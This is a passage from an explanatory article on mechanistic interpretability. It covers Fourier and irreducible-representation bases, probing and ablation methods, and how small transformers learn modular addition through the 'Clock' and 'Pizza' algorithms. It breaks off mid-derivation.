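# When a mathematically natural basis matches a neural network's internal representation

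## Bases, groups and what it means for one to match a network

A neural network turns an input into an answer by computing long lists of numbers. Training sets the rules that produce these numbers, which are usually hard to interpret just by reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often rewrite the numbers in a coordinate system from mathematics and check whether the network looks simpler. They might use sums of sines and cosines, or of functions from the theory of symmetry. This works for small networks trained to add modulo 113, which rely on a few frequencies. In other cases, the new coordinates reveal a pattern the network doesn't use, or obscure one it does. Telling these cases apart takes some linear algebra, some group theory and a few experimental techniques.

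### Activations and the choice of axes

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network small enough to describe in full. It receives two items, a and b, from a fixed list of n, and must output the item c that a rule assigns to the pair. For each item the network stores an *embedding*, a list of 256 numbers. The embeddings of a and b together feed a layer of 128 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called *ReLU*. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its *activation*, and the 128 activations together form an *activation vector*. The network then computes weighted sums of the activations to produce n *logits*, one score for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Most of today's language models are transformers, which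 are far larger, but the same terms apply to them. A transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, for each word or word fragment (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This vector starts as an embedding, and every layer adds its output to it.

A list of 128 numbers is also a point in a 128-dimensional space with one axis for each unit, but an analyst can use other axes. A *basis* is a set of reference directions such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. For example, the vector (3, 1) has coordinates 3 and 1 along the usual axes, but 2 and 1 along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), because 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) = (3, 1). Both pairs of coordinates fully describe the same vector.

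In some parts of a network, the original axes have no special status. *ARO* (2026) sets out the argument for the residual stream of a modern transformer: if you rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the network computes exactly the same function. In practice, some axes do become special during training, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) mentions a commonly suspected cause, the Adam training procedure, which does not treat all directions alike. Inside a ReLU layer, the axes are part of the computation because ReLU acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if you first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Even in a ReLU layer, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns, analyzing one unit at a time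 will not be illuminating if the network keeps its information in directions that combine several units.

The Fourier basis is usually a basis for functions on the inputs rather than for activation vectors. In a table of activations with a row for each input and a column for each unit, each row is an activation vector. Each column lists one unit's activations on input 0, input 1, input 2 and so on, so it is a function on the inputs. Fourier analysis rewrites these columns in the Fourier basis. This is useful in practice because rotating the units mixes the columns but doesn't change the total amount of each frequency in the table. The result does depend on the order in which the analyst lists the inputs.

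### The Fourier basis on five points

Suppose there are five inputs, 0 to 4, arranged in a circle so that 0 follows 4. The *discrete Fourier transform* turns a function f on these points into five new numbers:

$$\hat f(k)=\sum_{t=0}^{4} f(t)\,e^{-2\pi i k t/5},\qquad k=0,1,2,3,4.$$

Each sum measures how well f lines up with a wave that makes k turns in five steps; the complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents the transform as a change of basis much like any other. Four-fifths of a turn forwards at each step is the same as one-fifth of a turn backwards, so k = 4 repeats the frequency of k = 1, and k = 3 likewise repeats that of k = 2. In real numbers, the *Fourier basis* on five points therefore has five directions: a constant, a cosine and a sine of frequency 1, and a cosine and a sine of frequency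 2.

The function f(t) = cos(2πt/5) has five nonzero values, 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, at t = 0 to 4. Its Fourier transform is 2.5 at k = 1 and k = 4 and zero everywhere else. These two coefficients correspond to a single direction of the real Fourier basis, the cosine at frequency 1, with weight 1. A slight shift turns the wave into a mixture of cosine and sine at the same frequency, so analysts count frequencies rather than single directions.

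The numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 use all five directions, with weights of 2.80 on the constant, 0.32 and −0.82 on the cosine and sine of frequency 1, and −0.12 and −2.08 on those of frequency 2. The weighted waves add up to the original numbers exactly (up to rounding), even though the numbers didn't come from waves. This works because five independent directions in a five-dimensional space can express any list of five numbers.

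A complete basis reproduces every vector exactly, so a successful reconstruction is no evidence about the network. For example, any layer can be written in sines and cosines, whatever the network has learned. A vector is *sparse* in a basis if a few of the basis directions describe it almost entirely. Sparseness can be evidence that the basis matches the network, but only if it exceeds what chance would give and the network relies on those few directions.

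A single frequency can account for much of the variation by chance, especially when there are few points. In the example, frequency 2 accounts for 85 per cent of the variation of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 around their mean, but five points allow only two frequencies. If someone draws five numbers independently from a bell curve, the larger of the two shares is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 100 per cent, so it reaches 85 per cent about three times in ten. On 113 points there are 56 frequencies, and the largest share in random data averages about 8 per cent, so a share of 85 per cent would be extraordinary. In a plot of the amounts against frequency, the *spectrum*, it would appear as a *Fourier peak*, a frequency with a much larger amount than its neighbours. Random numbers are also a lenient comparison, because any quantity that changes smoothly along the inputs concentrates on low frequencies,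 whether or not a network computes anything with waves.

### Six permutations and their irreps

Sines and cosines suit inputs that wrap around in a circle. For tasks with other symmetries, group theory supplies a suitable basis. A *group* is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. The operation must be associative, there must be an identity (an element that changes nothing), and every element must have an inverse. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, where 3 + 4 = 2. Stander and colleagues point out that the natural numbers do not form a group under ordinary addition, because only 0 has an inverse.

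The six ways to rearrange three objects also form a group, where the operation is doing one rearrangement after another. Unlike in addition, the result can depend on which comes first. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

A *subgroup* is a part of a group that is itself a group. The two rearrangements that leave C in the last place, ABC and BAC, form one. So do the three even rearrangements, ABC, BCA and CAB, which take an even number of swaps. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a *coset*, and the cosets of a subgroup divide the whole group into equal-sized pieces that do not overlap. The order of combination can matter, so mathematicians distinguish left and right cosets. For the subgroup {ABC, BAC}, if the subgroup's move comes first and the fixed move second,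 the cosets sort the rearrangements by where C ends up: {ABC, BAC}, {ACB, BCA} and {CAB, CBA}. If the fixed move comes first, they sort by which object ends up last: {ABC, BAC}, {ACB, CAB} and {BCA, CBA}. The subgroup of even rearrangements has the same two cosets in either order, the even rearrangements and the odd ones.

A *representation* assigns a matrix to each group element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The obvious representation of the six rearrangements uses 3×3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. It splits into a one-dimensional piece and a two-dimensional piece. The one-dimensional piece consists of the vectors with three equal entries, which every matrix leaves unchanged. On the two-dimensional piece, each rearrangement acts as a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle whose corners are the three places. Neither piece splits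 further. A representation that cannot be split is called an *irreducible representation*, or *irrep*.

The six rearrangements have exactly three irreps, up to a change of axes. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every rearrangement. The sign irrep assigns 1 to even rearrangements and −1 to odd ones. The triangle irrep assigns a 2×2 matrix to each rearrangement, and the table below gives the entries when C's starting place is on the horizontal axis. The last column gives the triangle irrep's *character*, which is the trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries).

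| Result | Trivial | Sign | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| BCA | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −1 |
| CAB | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.5 | −1 |
| BAC | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ACB | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CBA | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |

The six columns other than the character are each a function on the six elements. Any two of them are at right angles, meaning that their row-by-row products add up to zero. Functions on the group form a six-dimensional space, so these six columns are a basis for it. There are six because the irreps have dimensions 1, 1 and 2, and a d×d matrix has d² entries, which gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Chughtai and colleagues state the general theorems that, over the complex numbers, the squared dimensions of a finite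 group's irreps add up to the size of the group and the matrix entries of different irreps are always at right angles.

The Fourier transform carries over as well. For a function f on a group G and an irrep ρ of dimension $d_\rho$, Stander and colleagues give the transform and its exact inverse as

$$\hat f(\rho)=\sum_{a\in G} f(a)\,\rho(a),\qquad f(g)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\rho} d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\hat f(\rho)\,\rho(g^{-1})\right].$$

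For the numbers modulo n, this is the ordinary Fourier transform, because the irreps of a cyclic group are its frequencies. Frequency k assigns to each number x a rotation of the plane by 2πkx/n, and adding two numbers adds their angles. A rotation matrix contains only a cosine and a sine, repeated up to sign, which is why five points need 1 + 2 + 2 real directions. The character of frequency k is 2cos(2πkx/n).

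A character is largest at the identity, where the matrix has ones on the diagonal and the trace equals the dimension. The product of a and b can therefore be found by computing the character of abc⁻¹ for every candidate c, since the correct c makes abc⁻¹ the identity and gets the highest score. Writing a trained network's activations in the irrep basis doesn't show that the network uses this method, because the basis is as complete as the Fourier basis and can reproduce any activations, including those of an untrained network.

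### Three claims that sound alike

"The network works in the Fourier basis" can mean several things:

- (a) The basis describes the activations compactly.
- (b) The network's later steps use those coordinates, so that its answers depend on them.
- (c) The basis identifies the algorithm, the series of steps by which the network gets from input to answer.

Each of these senses is stricter than the one above it, and papers do not always specify which they use. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) treats any choice of coordinates as an experimental hypothesis, and choosing them does not imply that the computation is organised along them. That seems the right approach to all three senses.

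Comparing the spectrum with a fair baseline gives evidence about (a), and so does *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on, so its basis comes from the activations and is not fixed in advance. Barez and colleagues trace its use on neural networks to Elman, who in 1991 used it to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.

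A *linear probe* is a simple linear classifier trained to read a property off a network's activation vector. Alain and Bengio proposed such probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They noted that linear classifiers do better on later layers, even though a later layer never holds more information about the input than an earlier one. The improvement comes from the form of the information, so a probe tests whether a property is present in a form that a linear classifier can read. If the probe fails, the property may still be present in another form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. If it succeeds, the information is available, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes from causal use. For example, if a layer carries waves of frequency 1 and frequency 2, but the weights leading to the logits are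 orthogonal to every frequency-2 component, the spectrum has two peaks and a probe can read both, but the network's answers depend only on frequency 1.

Testing claim (b) therefore requires intervening in the network. *Ablation* removes a part or a direction of the activity, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see whether the network's behaviour gets worse. *Activation patching*, which is more selective, copies activity from one run of the network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations of one layer on the Louvre prompt, inserts them while the network processes the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both techniques work on a single direction of a chosen basis as well as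 on whole units.

However, a network may use a coordinate even if removing it changes nothing, because another component may also be enough to produce the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish testing whether activity is sufficient from testing whether it is necessary, since neither implies the other. The first test restores correct activity in a run on an altered prompt, and the second corrupts it in a normal run.

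Claim (c) can fail even where (a) and (b) hold. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when C ends up in the last place and 0 otherwise. Its output depends only on which coset the permutation belongs to, and is 1 on one coset and 0 on the other two. In the basis of the table, the unit exactly equals one third of the trivial column plus two thirds of the top-left column, with zero weight on the other four. The unit is therefore sparse in the irrep basis, and a network that relied on it would perform worse if those two directions were ablated. But this doesn't show that the network multiplies 2×2 matrices. An ambiguity of this kind underlies the dispute over what networks trained on permutations of five and six objects compute.

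Many of these small networks *grokked* during training, meaning that they first memorised their training examples and began to answer unseen ones correctly only much later, often quite suddenly. Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had fully grokked, because such networks have often formed clean general mechanisms that are easier to interpret. Small networks like these are also practical to study exhaustively. A network that combines two numbers modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can record its activations on every one.

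## Modular addition and the Fourier basis

In January 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported discovering grokking in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024), they found it by accident when a team member who was training a network to add modulo 97 went on holiday and forgot to stop the run. When the team projected the network's internal vectors for the numbers onto a plane, the numbers formed a circle, although nobody had explicitly given the network the rule that they wrap around. The OpenAI paper didn't explain how the network used the circle to add.

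Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum studied that question in a simpler network. They described the algorithm they found in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), and Nanda, Chan and colleagues tested it more thoroughly in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). This remains the best-known case of a mathematical basis matching what a network computes.

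### The network and the first circles

The network is a single-layer transformer. Its input is the sequence a, b, "=", where a and b are numbers from 0 to 112, and it must output a + b modulo 113. Each number has a 128-dimensional embedding. Four *attention heads* bring information from a and b to the "=" position. Each head takes a weighted average over the two positions, with weights that depend on a and b. The result goes into a ReLU layer of 512 units, and weighted sums of the units' activations give 113 logits.

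Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They also used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps reinforcing it. The network soon got every training example right, but it did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The final *loss* on the test pairs, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

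Periodic patterns were visible in the network before anyone chose the Fourier basis, which counts in favour of that basis. Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, recalled that circles appeared whenever one reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions, and that a heat map of one unit's activation over all pairs showed a repeating pattern. Lieberum had noticed early on that the activations and weights were strongly periodic, so a Fourier transform was the natural thing to try. Even so, Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he spent a week and a half studying the weights before he worked out the algorithm, and another week or two refining it. He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the same algorithm independently.

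The transform showed that the trained embedding is very sparse in the Fourier basis, with non-negligible amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An untrained embedding is not sparse in this basis. As Nanda explained, the transform only rotates the table of embeddings, and there is no reason to expect a rotation to make a random table sparse.

The rest of the network uses only five of the six frequencies, called its *key frequencies*. The sixth, frequency 31, is plainly present in the embedding but plays no significant part in the later steps, and Nanda and Lieberum did not know why. So even in this unusually clean network, a Fourier peak in one layer doesn't guarantee that the next layer uses it.

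### Adding by rotation

For a frequency k, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The algorithm uses the rotations from the previous section, in which each number x becomes a turn by the angle $w_k x$. A full turn changes nothing, so the wrap-around at 113 comes for free. The steps are:

1. For each key frequency, the embedding turns a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles, $\alpha=w_k a$ and $\beta=w_k b$. This sounds hard but is easy, because the network never needs the sine of an arbitrary number. It needs 113 stored values, and an embedding is a lookup table.
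2. The attention heads and the ReLU layer multiply these values together and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights rotate back by its angle, $\gamma=w_k c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)=\cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma+\sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma.$$

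4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

Multiplying two rotation matrices and reading off the entries gives the identities in step 2. In step 3, c is fixed for each logit, so the weights can store $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ as constants, and a weighted sum is enough. The cosine in step 3 is half the character of frequency k at a + b − c, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

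The arithmetic is easier to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 7, where 5 + 4 equals 2. At frequency 1, each unit adds a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°, so 5 is a rotation by 257° and 4 is a rotation by 206°. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. The corresponding angle is 103°, the rotation for 2. Rotating back by each candidate c gives the scores in the second column below, and the other columns add further frequencies with equal weight.

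| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 come close. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap between the right answer and the runners-up from 0.38 to 1.60, because candidates that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. For a wrong c, the angles 2πk(a + b − c)/7 for k = 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. The k = 0 term is 1, so the other six add up to −1. These six form three equal pairs, k and 7 − k, and the score includes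 one term from each pair, which gives −0.5.

With a single frequency modulo 113, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, whichever frequency the network uses. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 gets this score because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.99, so adding the two scores removes the near-tie. If all five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

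In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to add modulo 23, using every pair of inputs. Each of the 512 units learned a single frequency, and together they covered all 11. The researchers proved that such a network can approximate a flawed version of an *indicator function*, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. They argue that earlier work had identified the single-frequency units without fully explaining how they combine into a solution.

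### Where the multiplication happens

Multiplying a value that depends on a by one that depends on b is difficult for a network because weighted sums can't do it. Nanda and colleagues traced the products to two places. The first is a pair of the four attention heads, in which both the attention weights and the information they multiply are waves of the same frequency, so each head's output contains products of waves. The attention weights of the other two heads add up to almost exactly 1, and together these heads seem to do little more than amplify the embedding's waves.

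The ReLU layer supplies products as well, which surprised Nanda and Lieberum. They give the approximation

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5+\cos wa+\cos wb)\approx 0.71+0.695\cos wa+0.695\cos wb+0.43\cos wa\cos wb.$$

The input to the ReLU is the sum of a term that depends on a and a term that depends on b. Whether the ReLU outputs zero depends on both a and b, so its output can't be split in the same way and includes a product of a term in a and a term in b. The output also contains a constant and waves in a or b alone, which don't help compute the answer. These cancel when the output weights combine many units.

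### Compact description and actual use

Evidence at every stage of the network supports claim (a) of the previous section, that the Fourier basis describes the network compactly. For 433 of the 512 units in the ReLU layer, a combination of waves and products of two waves, all at one frequency, explains over 85 per cent of the variance. At the output, the logits form a table of 113 × 113 × 113 numbers, and a weighted sum of five cosines, one per key frequency, explains 95 per cent of their variance with only five adjustable weights. A fit this good seems unlikely to come from the analyst's choice of basis alone, though how much energy would fall in a few frequencies by chance needs a separate calculation.

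The weights are good evidence for claim (b), that the network's answers depend on these coordinates. The matrix that maps the 512 activations to the logits uses almost only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto each of these directions, and each projection was close to a single wave in a + b, which explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. So the last step of the network uses the quantities that step 2 of the algorithm should produce.

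They also changed the network's activity and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 units by their one-frequency approximations | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at key frequencies in the ReLU layer | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the logits read | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

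Removing the ten directions makes the network worse than uniform guessing. This is weak evidence, because the output weights use almost nothing else, so removing these directions would ruin the network's performance whatever they contained. The third row is stronger evidence. It keeps only what the algorithm needs from the activations, and the network does slightly better than before, which shows that the waves in a + b are sufficient. To test whether they are necessary, Nanda and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from the logits. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

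Some of these ablations can't be done on a single input. To remove a frequency from the logits, the researcher has to run all 12,769 pairs through the network, treat each logit as a function on the pairs, and filter that function. Nanda told AXRP that this procedure was somewhat weird and that it was reasonable to take issue with it. By contrast, the researcher can remove one of the ten directions from the activation vector for each input separately.

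The result also holds beyond one training run. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights each used three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks. Removing the key frequencies raised their loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it. Nanda and colleagues also varied the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of training data. They concluded that every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some version of the algorithm.

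The Fourier basis did not always fit this well. One network, trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, got over 99.95 per cent of the test pairs right, but cosines at its two key frequencies explained only 64 per cent of the variance of its logits. Networks trained with *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, had embeddings that were not sparse in the Fourier basis, even when they were just as accurate. Cosines still explained 86 to 89 per cent of the variance of the logits in the accurate dropout networks, but an analyst who looked only at the embedding would have missed them.

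This evidence strongly supports (a) and (b) in the main network. A list of frequencies is not enough to establish claim (c), that the basis identifies the algorithm, because networks can add by other methods in the same basis.

### Restricted and excluded loss

To investigate when the trained network's dependence on five frequencies began, Nanda and colleagues built two measures from their ablations and applied them to copies of the network saved throughout training.

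*Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network could do with the Fourier algorithm alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from the logits and everything else is kept. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect it. If the excluded loss is high, the network must therefore be using the Fourier algorithm even for examples it had once memorised.

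During the first 1,400 passes, the training loss and excluded loss fell together while the restricted loss stayed high, as expected if the network was memorising. From then until about 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall. Performance on the test pairs improved suddenly only in the last phase, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, which Nanda and colleagues call *cleanup*. During this phase, the weights shrank sharply, and both the embedding and the output weights became much sparser in the Fourier basis. In their account, the Fourier algorithm was largely in place before cleanup began, and weight decay then removed the memorised solution that had been causing errors on the test pairs.

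Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. Unlike a spectrum of the finished network, these measures show the network coming to rely on particular frequencies over thousands of training passes, while its test performance does not reflect the change.

The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that memorisation doesn't happen to favour the key frequencies, which Nanda thought was probably true but not entirely obvious. It also can be used only after training, because one has to know the final network's frequencies before looking for them in the earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues had no threshold for predicting when the network would grok.

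### Why the task favoured the analyst

Modular addition was close to an ideal test. The inputs are few and can all be listed, so the Fourier transform is exact and the ablations can cover every case. There is only one task, and the right answer is always known. Most importantly, the task is itself a group operation, so group theory supplies the basis and limits the search to 56 frequencies, with nothing for the analyst to tune. Most language model behaviour lacks these advantages because the possible inputs are endless, many tasks share the same activations, and no theorem determines which functions to try.

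Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks do. Nanda later wrote that people take too much interest in the specific algorithm. He saw the main achievement as showing that a trained network can be reverse-engineered at all.

The algorithm also appears within a slightly larger task. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with addition modulo 59. The network must look up the value of b before it can add. Exoo and colleagues found that attention fetches the numbers and the same ReLU layer then adds them, whether they come from variables or appear directly. The inputs to that layer's units closely match the predicted sums of cosines. Isolated from the rest of the network, this adding circuit gets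 99.94 per cent of all pairs right. Exoo and colleagues explained the lookup step, which has no such basis, by tracing which positions attend to which.

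## One basis, several algorithms for modular addition

Two networks can place the numbers on the same kind of circle and get every sum right, yet combine the numbers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such a pair among one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied. The other had attention weights fixed to be equal for both positions. PCA showed circles in both networks' embeddings, with principal components that were almost perfect waves.

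The network with ordinary attention seemed to use the trigonometric algorithm of the previous section. Zhong and colleagues named it *Clock* because it adds angles as an hour hand does, and other researchers have since proposed a version for language models. The network with fixed attention has to use a different method, because its attention layer can only add the two embeddings and so can't multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. Zhong and colleagues called this method *Pizza*.

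### Averaging two points on a circle

Let $w=2\pi k/59$ for one frequency k, so that the embedding of a is the point $E_a=(\cos wa,\sin wa)$. Fixed attention gives the ReLU layer the midpoint of two such points, up to scale:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The bracket contains half the summed angle, so averaging already gives the network a quantity that depends on a + b. However, halving an angle leaves two possible directions, 180° apart. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is at 231°, while the midpoint of 0 and 2 is at 51°, in the opposite direction, although both pairs add up to 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, which gave the method its name.

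Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because twice 231° and twice 51° are both 103° after whole turns, which is the direction of 2. A ReLU layer can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. The output weights then compare the result with each candidate c, as in Clock. The logits at one frequency are:

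$$\text{Clock: }\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)\qquad \text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when a = b and shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so Pizza can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite points, but with 59 points the factor still falls as low as 0.03.

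Using several frequencies can fix this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. The table gives the Pizza factor for each pair that adds up to 2 modulo 7.

| Pair | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

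For inputs 3 and 6, the right answer scores only 0.08 higher than the best wrong answer at frequency 1. Adding the scores for frequency 2 raises the lead to 0.76.

The trained Pizza network depended on this repair. It got 32.8 per cent of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of its embeddings, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles.

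As a more specific remedy, each of the Pizza network's three main circles also had a partner with twice the frequency, on which nearly opposite numbers almost coincide. The partner adds $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$ to the logits, which favours the right answer where the main circle is weakest. By the end of training, removing these partners lowered accuracy only to 99.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network formed them early to compensate for the weak pairs and that weight decay later pruned them.

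### Telling Clock from Pizza

A Fourier transform of the embeddings would not have separated the two networks. Zhong and colleagues used three other measurements:

- *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the responses are identical. The average similarity was 99.4 per cent in the Pizza network and 33.4 per cent in the Clock network.
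- *Distance irrelevance* takes the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, and divides it by the spread over all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts. It was 0.17 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock.
- With a single circle left in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance of the logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

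They then trained many networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary before they learned Clock. But the architecture doesn't fully determine the algorithm. After several tries, a very wide network with ordinary attention also learned Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.16. Some networks may mix the two methods, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

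Not all the networks arranged the numbers in circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers met the strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not establish how these networks add.

### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

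The Fourier description of Pizza gave the waves that enter and leave the ReLU layer, but not how hundreds of units together turn half the angle into the full angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed this doubling by running every input through the layer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained it from the weights of networks with fixed attention.

They wrote each unit's waves as an amplitude and a *phase*, the angle by which a wave is shifted. Most units had one dominant frequency, the same in their input and output weights. At that frequency, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases of the units were spread roughly evenly around the circle. Leaving aside the Pizza factor, a unit with input phase φ therefore contributes $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2+\phi)]\cos(wc+2\phi)$ to the logit for c. Adding up many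 evenly spread units approximates an integral over all phases:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

This follows from substituting $\theta=w(a+b)/2+\phi$, which turns the second cosine into $\cos(2\theta-w(a+b-c))$. That splits into a cosine and a sine of 2θ, and the sine part cancels by symmetry. The ReLU is zero outside −π/2 to π/2, and the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over that range is 2/3. The answer depends on the full angle $w(a+b)$ because the output phase is doubled.

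Each unit thus works like one rectangle in a school approximation of the area under a curve. Its phase $\phi_i$ fixes where the height is measured, and its weights fix the width. To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to zero, so they applied the bound to the absolute-value part. Its integrand, h, changes at a rate of at most 2, so

$$\left|\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}h(\phi)\,d\phi-\sum_i r_i\,h(\phi_i)\right|\le 2\sum_i\int_{I_i}|\phi-\phi_i|\,d\phi,$$

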